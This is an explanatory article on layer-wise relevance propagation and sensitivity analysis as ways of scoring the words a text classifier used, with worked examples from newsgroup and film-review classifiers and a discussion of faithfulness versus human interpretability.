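# Explaining text classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation: comparisons with sensitivity analysis and tests of human interpretability

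## Text classifiers and two ways of scoring their words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. It may sort newsgroup posts by topic, or film reviews by how favourable they are. It computes a number for each class, called the class score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Many classifiers are neural networks, which combine so many numbers to compute a score that nobody can tell from the score alone which words produced it.

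Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for identifying the words a text classifier used. It traces one class score back through the classifier and gives each word a positive or negative relevance score. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Arras, Horn and colleagues first applied it to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), where they compared it with sensitivity analysis (SA), an older method that scores words by derivatives. Researchers have since studied whether LRP is better than SA at identifying the words a classifier used, and whether people can make sense of the result.

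### Turning a text into numbers

The simplest numerical form of a text is a bag of words, a list of how many times each word in the vocabulary occurs in the text. It ignores word order, so "not good but funny" and "not funny but good" have the same bag. Words like *the* would dominate raw counts, so many systems use TFIDF weights (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiply each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In the newsgroup experiments in *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017), the factor is 1 + log((1 + N)/(1 + n)), where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text has a factor of 1. With the study's 11,314 training posts, a word that occurs in only one has a factor of about 9.6, if the logarithm is natural. The researchers then scaled each list so that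 the squares of its entries add up to 1.

A bag of words treats any two different words as equally unlike, so *physician* is as far from *doctor* as it is from *orbit*. Word vectors can capture similarities between words. Each vector is a list of numbers that represents one word, and training adjusts the lists until words used in similar ways have similar ones. The vectors in the newsgroup study come from word2vec and were trained by predicting a missing word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. Each vector has 300 components, so a post of 400 words becomes a 300 by 400 table of numbers, with the words still in order. A word that never occurred in the classifier's own training posts can still have a word2vec vector, whereas a bag-of-words classifier has no entry for it and ignores it.

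### Three classifiers

A linear support vector machine (linear SVM) has one fixed weight per class for every vocabulary word. Its score for a class is the sum of weight times value over the words in the text, plus a constant called the bias: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Training chooses the weights so that the boundary between the texts of one class and all other texts has the widest possible margin on both sides. With 20 classes and a vocabulary of 70,631 words, the newsgroup SVM has about 1.4 million weights, but its score is still easy to split into contributions from individual words because each word adds its own term.

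A convolutional network applies filters to word vectors. Each filter is a set of weights that covers a few neighbouring words (two, in the most accurate of the newsgroup networks). The network slides each filter along the text. At every position it multiplies the components of the two word vectors by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. Max pooling then keeps only the highest value from each filter. In a post of 400 words, each filter produces 399 values, and max pooling discards 398 of them. The newsgroup network has 800 filters, so 800 numbers remain, and each class score is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a bias.

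A recurrent network processes words one at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, at each word. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the state depends on a separate memory, and gates control what enters and leaves that memory. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another number to set how much of it passes. At each word the network computes the new memory as (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new candidate value), and an output gate sets how much of the memory reaches the state. A bidirectional LSTM consists of two such networks, one processing the words forwards and the other backwards. It joins their final states and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the joined list. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) examines a bidirectional LSTM that classifies film reviews.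 Each of its final states has 60 numbers, and the 120 together give scores for five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". Because the gates depend on the words, the same word can affect the score strongly in one sentence and weakly in another, and unlike an SVM's, the score is not a sum with one term per word.

### Sensitivity analysis

Let f(x) be the class score for an input x, and let xᵢ be one of the numbers that make up the input. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. SA squares it:

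Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The list of all these derivatives is the gradient, and the SA scores of a text add up to the gradient's squared length. Ordinary neural-network software computes the gradient in one backward pass, so SA takes little computation. Squaring the derivatives removes their signs, so a word that raises the class score and a word that lowers it can have the same SA score. For a linear SVM, the derivative is the word's weight. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that sensitivity scores for a linear model are therefore the same for every input, however often a word occurs in it.

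Before LRP, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, trained a convolutional network on film reviews and used derivatives to pick out the sentences that mattered most. They took the derivative of the training loss under an inverted label, the opposite of what the network had predicted. They multiplied it by the word vector, component by component, and took the absolute value of the sum. This is the method later papers call gradient × input, except that it uses the loss and drops the sign. To check the selected sentences, they used a separate, simpler classifier, which reached 82.84% accuracy on the top-ranked fifth of each review's sentences, compared with 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on randomly chosen sentences.

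Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, used the absolute value of the derivative, which ranks the inputs exactly as SA does, and displayed it separately for each component of each word vector. For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network had large derivatives only in the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified the second clause alone as positive. The opening words must therefore have determined the classification, which the derivatives did not show. Li and colleagues suggested that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly non-linear models.

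### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues wanted to divide the score itself. They describe a classifier as a series of layers, from the input (pixels, in their case) to the output score, and require relevance scores in every layer to have the same total:

f(x) = … = sum of R over one layer = sum of R over the layer below = … = sum of R over the inputs

This requirement is called conservation. LRP starts at the output with the score of the target class, which is the class the user wants to explain and need not be the one the model predicted. Layer by layer, each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed when the network computed the score. Convolutional layers, max pooling and LSTM gates all need their own rules. A positive input score marks evidence for the target class, and a negative one marks evidence against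 it. In practice, the input scores often add up only approximately to the class score, because biases and a small constant that prevents division by zero can absorb some of the relevance.

For a linear SVM the division is simple. A word's LRP score is its weight times its value, plus an equal share of the bias. An invented linear classifier for the class "space", with raw word counts and a bias of zero, shows how far the result can differ from SA:

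| Word | Count in text | Weight | LRP score | SA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shuttle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| launch | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.36 |
| ride | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 (the class score) | 5.36 |

LRP ranks *launch* first because it occurs five times. SA ranks it last, behind *ride*, which counts against the class. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. SA measures how much a small change in a word's count would move the score, and one more *shuttle* would raise it by 2 while one more *launch* would raise it by only 0.6. LRP measures how much each word contributes to the existing score. Arras and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a picture of a car. SA concerns what would make it look more or less like a car, while LRP concerns what makes it a car.

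They call the second question more fundamental, which seems right for explaining a decision already made. Bach and colleagues give two reasons why derivatives are poorly suited to answering it. First, a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there, so a score can be high where the slope is almost zero. Second, they want to explain what separates an input from the point of maximum uncertainty, where the score is zero, and the gradient need not point towards the nearest such point. Both arguments are theoretical and come from the developers of LRP. Montavon, Müller and Samek co-wrote both the 2015 paper and the first comparisons on text. Experiments are needed to establish whether SA picks out worse words.

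Bach and colleagues point out that many different divisions of a score satisfy conservation, and some are useless. Suppose that each word in the table above received a share of the total in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. The shares would still add up to 3, but *ride* would score about +0.86, as though it were evidence for "space". Scores can therefore add up correctly without explaining anything. Because conservation allows many divisions, LRP is a family of methods, and its results depend on the rule chosen for each layer.

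### One score per word

With word vectors, both methods first score every component of every vector, which gives 300 scores per word in the newsgroup network. Single components have no recognisable meaning to a reader, so researchers add up the scores within each word. LRP's component scores are signed and can cancel when added, while SA's are squared derivatives and cannot. Summing keeps the totals unchanged, so the word scores of a text still add up to the class score for LRP and to the squared length of the gradient for SA.

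A heatmap shows the scores by colouring the words of the text. In the studies by Arras and colleagues, red marks positive scores and blue marks negative ones, with stronger colour for scores further from zero. SA heatmaps contain only red. Colours are scaled to the largest score in each text, so a deep red word in one text may have a much smaller score than a pale red word in another. With a convolutional network or an LSTM, each occurrence of a word gets its own score, while with a bag-of-words model all occurrences in a text share one score, regardless of context.

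### Faithfulness and human interpretability

The faithfulness of an explanation, such as a heatmap, is how well it reflects what the model used. This is separate from its human interpretability, which is how well people can understand it or use it for a task. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and criticize many authors for conflating the two.

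An explanation can describe a classifier accurately and still make little sense to a reader. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example from a non-linear SVM that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism. The SVM classified 94% of the test posts correctly. Its predictions were explained with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single text. For one prediction, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. A reader who expected the explanation to make sense would reject it, but it was probably accurate, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The fault was in the classifier and its data, and a more sensible-looking list of words would have hidden it.

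Conversely, an explanation can help people without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, although none of the heatmaps reflected how the model reasoned. They conclude that neither people's opinion of an explanation nor their success in using it can measure its faithfulness.

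It is less clear how to measure faithfulness, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions. A common proxy for word scores is deletion, which means removing the highest-scoring words and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the 2016 study by Arras and colleagues as an early use of deletion. They note that the method assumes each part of a text contributes to the prediction independently of the others, an assumption they decline to endorse.

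## The first test on text: a convolutional network sorting newsgroup posts

Arras and colleagues compared LRP with SA on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty internet discussion groups with names such as sci.space, sci.med and rec.motorcycles. The classifier predicts which group a post came from. The version they used has 11,314 training posts and 7,532 test posts from different periods. The groups are about equally large, so random guessing would be about 5% accurate.

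The researchers removed headers, punctuation and numbers from the posts and cut each post to its first 400 words. They trained their convolutional network on word2vec vectors. Each of its 800 two-word filters has 600 weights, one for every component of two word vectors. Training adjusted the weights of the filters and the output layer but left the word vectors unchanged. The network classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly. The best published accuracy the researchers knew of was 83.0%, but they were more interested in explaining a classifier than in improving on that figure.

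### How the class score travels back to the words

LRP starts with the target class's score, f, and gives every other class a relevance of zero. It then works backwards through the output layer, max pooling and the filters.

In the output layer, filter j has a pooled value xⱼ and an output weight wⱼ, and the class has a bias b. The score f is the sum of the products xⱼwⱼ over all 800 filters, plus b. Filter j receives the relevance

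Rⱼ = f × (xⱼwⱼ + (b + ε)/800) / (f + ε)

The stabilizer ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Arras and colleagues set its size to 0.01 and gave it the same sign as f. Their rule divides both the bias and the stabilizer equally among the filters, so the filters' relevance adds up to exactly f. Other versions of LRP don't redistribute the bias's and stabilizer's shares of the relevance to the filters.

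At the max pooling layer, layer-wise relevance propagation assigns all of a filter's relevance to the window that produced the filter's highest value.

The last rule divides a filter's relevance among the 600 numbers in its window. Let xᵢ be one of those numbers, vᵢ the filter's weight for it, and c the filter's bias. Let z be the sum of the products xᵢvᵢ over the window, plus c. This is the filter's value before the network replaces negative results with zero. Number i receives

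Rᵢ = Rⱼ × (xᵢvᵢ + (c + ε)/600) / (z + ε)

where ε now takes the sign of z. The step that replaces negative results with zero is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), and relevance passes through it unchanged. Many filters can have their highest value at the same window, and most words lie in two windows, so LRP adds up everything that each component receives, and then adds up the components of each word.

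### Three words and two filters

A very small network shows how the rules work. Suppose a text has three words, whose one-component vectors have the values 2, 1 and 3. Filter A has the weights (1, 1) and an output weight of +1. Filter B has the weights (1, 0) and an output weight of −1. The network has no biases, and ε is zero.

| Filter | Value at words 1 and 2 | Value at words 2 and 3 | After max pooling | Contribution to the score |
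|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | +4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The class score is 4 − 2 = 2, so LRP gives filter A a relevance of 4 and filter B a relevance of −2. Filter A has its highest value at words 2 and 3, which contributed 1 and 3 to it, so they receive relevances of 1 and 3. Filter B has its highest value at words 1 and 2. Only word 1 contributed to that value, because the filter's second weight is zero, so word 1 receives the whole −2. The scores for the three words are −2, 1 and 3, which add up to the class score of 2. With the stabilizer of 0.01 that Arras and colleagues used, the word scores would be −1.98, 0.99 and 2.99.

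SA measures how the class score responds to a small increase in each word's value. Raising word 1 raises filter B by the same amount, which lowers the class score, so the derivative is −1. Raising word 2 or word 3 raises filter A, so both derivatives are 1. SA squares the derivatives, so all three words get a score of 1.

| Word | Value | LRP score | SA score | Change in class score if the word is set to zero |
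|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

SA cannot distinguish the word that lowers the class score from the two that raise it. LRP can, but its scores do not predict how much the class score changes when a word is removed. Setting word 3 to zero lowers the class score by only 1, although the word's LRP score is 3. Without word 3, filter A has a value of only 1 at words 2 and 3, so max pooling takes the value 3 from words 1 and 2 instead, and the filter's pooled value falls from 4 to 3.

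This is a general limitation. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, examined five methods that give each input one number, including a version of LRP, and proved that these numbers correctly predict the effect of removing any group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. In the example, removing words 1 and 3 together lowers the class score by 2, but their LRP scores add up to 1, and the effects of removing them one at a time cancel out. Repetition in real posts causes a similar problem. If *orbit* occurs five times, a filter may take its highest value from one occurrence, and the other four receive no relevance from that filter even though any of them could replace it.

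### The word deletion tests

Arras and colleagues checked the scores by deleting words and classifying the posts again. To delete a word, they replaced its vector with zeros, which left the other words in their positions. They used the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 words after cleaning. The network had classified 4,154 of these correctly and 809 wrongly. For both groups, they scored the words with the true class as the target and deleted up to 50 words from each post. They computed the scores only once, before deleting any words, as they explained in their 2017 follow-up.

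They deleted words from the correctly classified posts, starting with the highest-scoring. Accuracy on these posts starts at 100% and should fall quickly if the scores identify words that supported the true class. They also deleted words from the wrongly classified posts, starting with the lowest-scoring. Accuracy on those posts starts at zero and should rise quickly if the scores identify words that counted against the true class. For comparison, they deleted words at random and averaged ten runs.

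Deleting words by LRP score lowered accuracy on the correctly classified posts faster than deleting them by SA score, and raised it faster on the wrongly classified posts. On the correctly classified posts, deleting words by SA score still reduced accuracy much faster than random deletion, so SA does find words that matter. On the wrongly classified posts, however, SA did worse than random deletion.

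That second result is less informative about SA than it might seem, because SA's failure follows from its scores never being negative, which is already clear from the formula. The lowest possible score is zero, which means that a small change to the word has no effect. Arras and colleagues report that the lowest SA scores were mostly exact zeros. In this network, a word scores zero if no filter has its highest value at a window that contains the word, and deleting such a word usually changes nothing. Random deletion at least removes some words that count against the true class.

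The 2017 follow-up added a test that is fairer to SA. The researchers again started with misclassified posts, but they scored the words for the wrongly predicted class and deleted the highest-scoring words first. This test requires no negative scores, because the words to delete are those that support the wrong class. LRP again raised accuracy fastest, so its advantage does not depend on the earlier test, which SA was bound to fail. The sign of a score still matters, because a word with a high SA score may count against the wrong class, and deleting it makes the mistake harder to correct.

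All three tests measure accuracy, which changes only when a different class gets the highest score, whereas LRP explains one class score at a time. A word may raise the score of sci.space by 2 and that of sci.med by 3. LRP would then count the word as support for sci.space, even though it makes the network less likely to predict that class. The tests therefore measure something slightly different from what LRP explains, but LRP still did well. Deleting words also creates texts unlike any in the training data, which led other researchers to design different tests.

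### A post about motion sickness

Arras and colleagues illustrated the difference in sign with a correctly classified sci.space post about why astronauts get motion sickness, which its writer compares to feeling sick on a roller coaster ride. They made heatmaps of the post for the target classes sci.space, sci.med and rec.motorcycles. LRP gave *ride* a strongly negative score for sci.space and sci.med, but not for rec.motorcycles. SA highlighted the word faintly in red for the same two classes, as if it were weak evidence for them.

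The LRP heatmap is plausible because one would expect *ride* in posts about motorcycles, but that doesn't show it is faithful to the classifier. A direct check would be to set the vector of *ride* to zero and see whether the score for sci.space rises, which the paper doesn't report doing. The deletion tests are better evidence because they cover thousands of posts that nobody selected by hand.

The 2016 study also used the relevance scores to build a single vector for each post. The researchers multiplied each word vector by the word's score, added up the results, and plotted the posts in two dimensions to see whether those on similar topics lay close together. With one score per word, LRP and SA gave plots of similar quality. The LRP plot was clearly better only when each component of a word vector kept its own score. The researchers judged the plots by eye. The scores were also for the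 class that the network had predicted, so some of the grouping may reflect its predictions. Still, LRP's advantage for whole words was much less obvious here than in the deletion tests. The 2017 follow-up turned the idea into a numerical measure, the explanatory power index, and used it to compare the network with an SVM.

### Why LRP is close to gradient × input

For this kind of network, LRP is almost the same as a much simpler calculation. Suppose that ε is zero and that each bias keeps its own share of the relevance instead of passing it to the inputs. The rule for the output layer becomes

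Rⱼ = f × xⱼwⱼ / f = xⱼwⱼ

If a filter's pooled value is positive, it is equal to z, because a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Number i in the winning window then receives

Rᵢ = xⱼwⱼ × xᵢvᵢ / z = xᵢ × vᵢwⱼ

The pooled value xⱼ and the denominator z cancel. What remains is the input xᵢ multiplied by vᵢwⱼ, and vᵢwⱼ is the derivative of the class score with respect to xᵢ through this filter. If xᵢ rises by a small amount, the filter's value rises by vᵢ times that amount and the class score by vᵢwⱼ times that amount. If the filter has its highest value at another window, or its highest value is zero, a small change in xᵢ has no effect through this filter. The derivative is then zero, and so is the relevance. Adding up all the filters and windows gives

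Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is gradient × input. In the three-word example, the derivatives are −1, 1 and 1 and the word values are 2, 1 and 3, so the products are −2, 1 and 3, which match the LRP scores.

The same cancellation occurs at every layer of a deeper ReLU network. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues published the derivation in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the same year as the first text experiments, and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) calls the result well known. Ancona and colleagues proved a more general version, in which LRP with a negligible ε is gradient × input with the derivative of each non-linear function replaced by the function's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, the derivative and this ratio are the same, 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. For a sigmoid, which LSTMs use for their gates, they are very different because the output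 is 0.5 when the input is zero, so the ratio becomes enormous near zero. The equivalence therefore applies to the newsgroup network but not to the bidirectional LSTM.

As a result, LRP shares a weakness of gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which two inputs of −1 switch off a ReLU that would be active if both inputs were zero. Together the inputs lower the output from 0.5 to 0.1. But a small change in either would leave the ReLU off, so both derivatives are zero and gradient × input gives both inputs a score of zero. Something similar could happen in a text if a filter responds to *good* except when *not* comes before it. In "not good", *not* keeps the filter's value at zero, and neither SA nor gradient × input includes that effect in the word's score.

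### The stabilizer and the bias

The scores in the newsgroup study are not exactly gradient × input, because ε was not zero and the biases did not keep their shares of the relevance. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the equivalence fails when ε is not zero, and describes gradient × input as noisy for deep networks. A larger ε can reduce this noise. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports smoother scores with an ε of 0.1, which weakens the relevance passing through units with small values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), however, describes the size of ε as somewhat arbitrary and a possible source of noise. It recommends gradient × input, which involves no division and so needs no ε.

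The newsgroup study divided ε equally among each filter's inputs, so the stabilizer evens out the relevance within a layer without reducing the total. If a filter without a bias has a value of 0.01, the same as ε, half of its relevance is split equally among its 600 inputs and the other half in proportion to their contributions. If the filter's value is 1, only about 1% is split equally. The stabilizer probably made little difference here, because the network has only two layers of weights and a filter with a value near 0.01 contributes little to the class score unless its output weight is very large.

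Sharing the bias can have a larger effect. Suppose filter A in the three-word example has a bias of 2. Its highest value, still at words 2 and 3, rises from 4 to 6, and the class score rises from 2 to 4.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Left with the bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP with the bias shared among the inputs | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

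Each of the two words in filter A's winning window receives half of the bias, whatever its own value. In the newsgroup network, a word can therefore gain or lose relevance because many filters have their highest values at a window that contains it. Even a word whose vector is all zeros, and which contributed nothing to any filter, can receive a score. The bias of the output layer has a similar effect, because each of the 800 filters receives an equal share, including filters with a pooled value of zero. Distributing the biases this way makes the word scores add up to the class score, but it also means that part of each score has nothing to do with the word itself.

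Arras and colleagues do not report the size of the network's biases or test gradient × input, so it is unclear how much the two rankings differed. Results from a similar network suggest that the difference is small. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) trained a convolutional network on the same newsgroups, with filters five words wide. They joined ten sentences from different posts into a single text and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a post in the class that the network predicted. With LRP it did in 89% of texts, the same as with gradient × input. But their version of LRP let the biases keep their share of the relevance and used a stabilizer of 0.001, so it was closer to gradient × input than Arras and colleagues' version.

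### What LRP adds to the gradient

If LRP is roughly gradient × input, its advantage over SA must come mostly from the multiplication by the input. Let x be a word's vector and g the gradient of the class score with respect to it. The SA score of the word is |g|², the squared length of the gradient. Its gradient × input score, summed over the components, is

g · x = |g| × |x| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The formula includes the length of the word vector, |x|, which SA ignores. It also includes cos θ, which gives the score its sign and makes it small when the two vectors are nearly at right angles. A word can have a steep gradient, and so a high SA score, and still contribute almost nothing to the class score because its vector points in a direction that makes no difference to it.

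Arras and colleagues attribute LRP's better results partly to its signed scores and more generally to the two methods' different aims. Both explanations are reasonable, but the deletion tests compared only |g|² with something close to g · x, so they cannot show how much each part of the formula contributed. To separate the effects, one could also delete words in order of |g| × |x|, which adds the length of the word vector, and in order of the absolute value of g · x, which adds the angle but not the sign.

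Arras and colleagues deleted words by setting their vectors to zero, which also favours LRP. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, gradient × input is a first-order approximation of how the output would change if an input were set to zero. It assumes that the slope at the current input stays the same all the way to zero. LRP's scores therefore approximate the change that the test makes, while SA's scores concern much smaller changes in any direction. This doesn't invalidate the test, because a method for finding the words a network used should give some indication of what happens without them. But replacing the words with something other than zero vectors might produce a smaller gap between the methods.

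Poerner and colleagues roughly estimate the combined effect of sign, length and angle. On their mixed newsgroup texts, gradient length, which ranks words exactly as SA does, put a word from the right class first 79% of the time, compared with 89% for gradient × input and 21% for random choice. These texts combine sentences from several newsgroups, so they probably contain more evidence against the predicted class than ordinary posts do, which makes a method that ignores sign more likely to choose a wrong word. The researchers also tested ordinary posts in which a person had marked the relevant words. Gradient length scored 74% on these and gradient × input 79%, but the comparison used fewer than 160 posts, so the gap amounts to only a handful of posts.

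Other evidence suggests that the sign is not always an advantage. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on three tasks and rated several ways of scoring words. Each rating averages several measures on a scale from 0 to 1, including how much the network's performance falls when the highest-scoring words are masked, how well the scores agree with words that people marked, and how well the scores predict the network's confidence.

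| Word score | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.875 | 0.796 | 0.631 |
| Length of the list of gradient × input products | 0.881 | 0.759 | 0.636 |
| Average of the gradient × input products | 0.576 | 0.662 | 0.613 |
| Random | 0.209 | 0.468 | 0.384 |

Multiplying by the input without keeping the sign made little difference. The signed average did worse on all three tasks, though only slightly on tweets. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between words. LRP's word scores may have the same problem, because summing a vector's components ranks the words in the same order as averaging them.

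These ratings do not directly contradict the newsgroup results, because they combine faithfulness with other qualities. The signed averages did especially badly at matching the words that people had marked, which is not a test of faithfulness. The masking measure also replaced words with a special mask token, whose vector need not be zero, so it did not favour gradient × input as the newsgroup tests did. Atanasova and colleagues did not test LRP, but it is closely related to gradient × input in these networks, so it probably would not have beaten the plain gradient on their overall rating. The case for LRP is stronger when the aim is to separate the words that support a class from those that count against it, which SA cannot do.

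## Are a convolutional network's explanations easier to understand than a linear SVM's?

In their 2017 follow-up, Arras and colleagues also used LRP to compare the convolutional network with a linear SVM. They concluded that the network is more explainable, which makes it "more comprehensible for humans". This is unexpected, because a linear SVM's class score is a plain sum with one term per word. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) list linear models among those that many researchers presume are simple enough for people to understand.

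The researchers trained three convolutional networks and named them CNN1, CNN2 and CNN3 after the number of words each filter covers. CNN2 is the network described above.

| Classifier | Filters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | none | 80.10% |
| CNN1 | 600 | 79.79% |
| CNN2 | 800 | 80.19% |
| CNN3 | 600 | 79.75% |

CNN2 correctly classifies only about seven more of the 7,532 test posts than the SVM. Arras and colleagues explain this near tie by noting that posts on different topics use such different words that a weighted sum of word counts is enough to separate them. The similar accuracy makes the comparison more useful, because any difference between the explanations can't simply come from one classifier being better at the task.

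### How LRP scores the SVM's words

Written as a formula, the LRP score of a word in the SVM is

Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ + b/D

Here xᵢ is the word's scaled TFIDF value, wᵢ is its weight for the target class, b is the bias, and D is the number of distinct vocabulary words in the post. The word scores add up exactly to the class score.

Sharing out the bias can make the SVM's LRP scores misleading, as it can in the network. Each class's SVM separates about 5% of the training posts from the other 95%, so its bias is probably negative. Suppose the bias is −1 and a post has 100 different words, each with a value of 0.1. Each word's LRP score is then reduced by 0.01. A word with a weight of 0.05 adds 0.005 to the class score, but its LRP score is −0.005, so a heatmap would show it in blue as evidence against the class. Arras and colleagues do not report the biases, so it is unclear how often this happened.

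### Two heatmaps of one post

Arras and colleagues made heatmaps of the sci.space post about motion sickness for CNN2 and the SVM, which had both classified it correctly. With sci.med as the target class, the SVM's heatmap had strong scores on *the*, *is* and *of*, some positive and some negative. It also had negative scores on *sickness*, *mental* and *distress*, as if they were evidence against a medical topic. CNN2's heatmap had fewer coloured words, most of them clearly related to the subject.

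The SVM gave no score to *weightlessness* for the target class sci.space because the word does not occur in the training posts. CNN2 could use it because the word's word2vec vector is similar to those of other words about space.

Most people would probably find CNN2's heatmap easier to read. But the comparison covers only one post, and the researchers judged it themselves. They write that the SVM's scores for words like *sickness* are mistaken. If so, the mistake is mostly in the classifier, because, apart from the bias, LRP reports exactly what each word added to the SVM's score.

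### Why *the* had a high score

One reason, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their TFIDF factor never falls below 1. If *the* occurs in 95% of the training posts and 20 times in the post being classified, its TFIDF value before scaling is about 21. A word that occurs in 50 training posts and once in this post has a value of only 6.4. Even a small weight on *the* can then produce a large score.

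The same five researchers used a different formula in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (Horn, Arras and colleagues, 2017). Its factor, log(N/n), is close to zero for a word that occurs in almost every text. In the example, *the* would have a value of about 1 and the rarer word 5.4. They trained linear SVMs on 10,000 paragraphs from cancer research papers, one to identify the type of cancer (95% accuracy) and one to identify the section of the paper (89.8%). They used LRP to find the most relevant words for each class, and judged that the words for lung cancer were characteristic of the disease. *Patients* still ranked fairly high because it occurs so often in some paragraphs, although it does little to distinguish one cancer from another.

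Horn and colleagues' results suggest that some of the odd words in the newsgroup study came from the TFIDF formula and had little to do with the SVM being linear. However, Horn and colleagues did not train a convolutional network, and they too judged the words themselves.

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) provides further evidence that linear SVMs need not rely on such words. The study compared linear SVMs with an LSTM and with BERT, a transformer network, on two collections of reviews labelled by sentiment and one of genuine and fake hotel reviews. It ranked words by the absolute size of their weights for the SVM, and by attention weights for the neural networks. Attention weights set how much each word counts when the network combines information from the whole text. Determiners, such as *the* and *a*, were under-represented among the important words for every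 model.

In Lai and colleagues' example, a restaurant review, the SVM's ten most important words include *fresh*, *favorite* and *sauce*, but also *can* and *even*. The LSTM's include *me* and *be*, and BERT's include a full stop. Lai and colleagues did not test LRP or convolutional networks, and they deliberately did not judge which explanations were better. But these lists give little reason to think that the most important words for neural networks are generally more meaningful than those for SVMs.

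Another possible reason for odd words is that a linear model may need to give weight to a feature that has no connection with the class. Better preprocessing would not prevent this. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example, in which one input is a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. The model can recover the signal exactly as x₁ − x₂, which gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of x₁, although x₂ contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

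Something similar could happen with words. Suppose *bus* is equally common in posts about space and other posts, but most posts that contain both *bus* and *shuttle* are about airport transport. An SVM might give *bus* a negative weight for sci.space to cancel part of the score from *shuttle*. *Bus* would then have a negative LRP score even in a post where it has nothing to do with the topic. Haufe and colleagues list LRP among methods that give importance to suppressors, and argue that people therefore can't check a model just by asking whether the highlighted words make sense.

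Nobody has shown that *the* is a suppressor in the newsgroup SVM. To find out, one would first have to check whether the word is equally common in every newsgroup. Convolutional networks can also use suppressors, so their explanations would not necessarily be easier to understand.

### The most relevant words for each newsgroup

Arras and colleagues also looked for the words that best represent each class. They chose a target class, ran LRP on all the test posts, including those from other newsgroups, and listed the words with the highest scores. The published paper lists twenty words per class and the preprint thirty.

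In the preprint by Arras and colleagues, CNN2's list for sci.space begins with *spacecraft* (11.0), *orbit* (10.8) and *NASA* (8.6). Its list for sci.med begins with *symptoms* (7.3) and *treatments* (6.6). Some listed words do not occur in the training posts. The researchers converted words to lower case only for the SVM, so *moon* and *Moon* both appear in CNN2's lists.

The SVM's lists have some less obvious entries:

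| Word | Class | Rank | Reason for the high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pat | sci.space | 7 | 54.1% of its training occurrences are in sci.space |
| henry | sci.space | 13 | 79.1% of its 201 training occurrences are in sci.space |
| nicho | sci.space | 20 | occurs only in nine training posts, all in sci.space |
| she | sci.med | 20 | occurs 18 times in a single sci.med test post |

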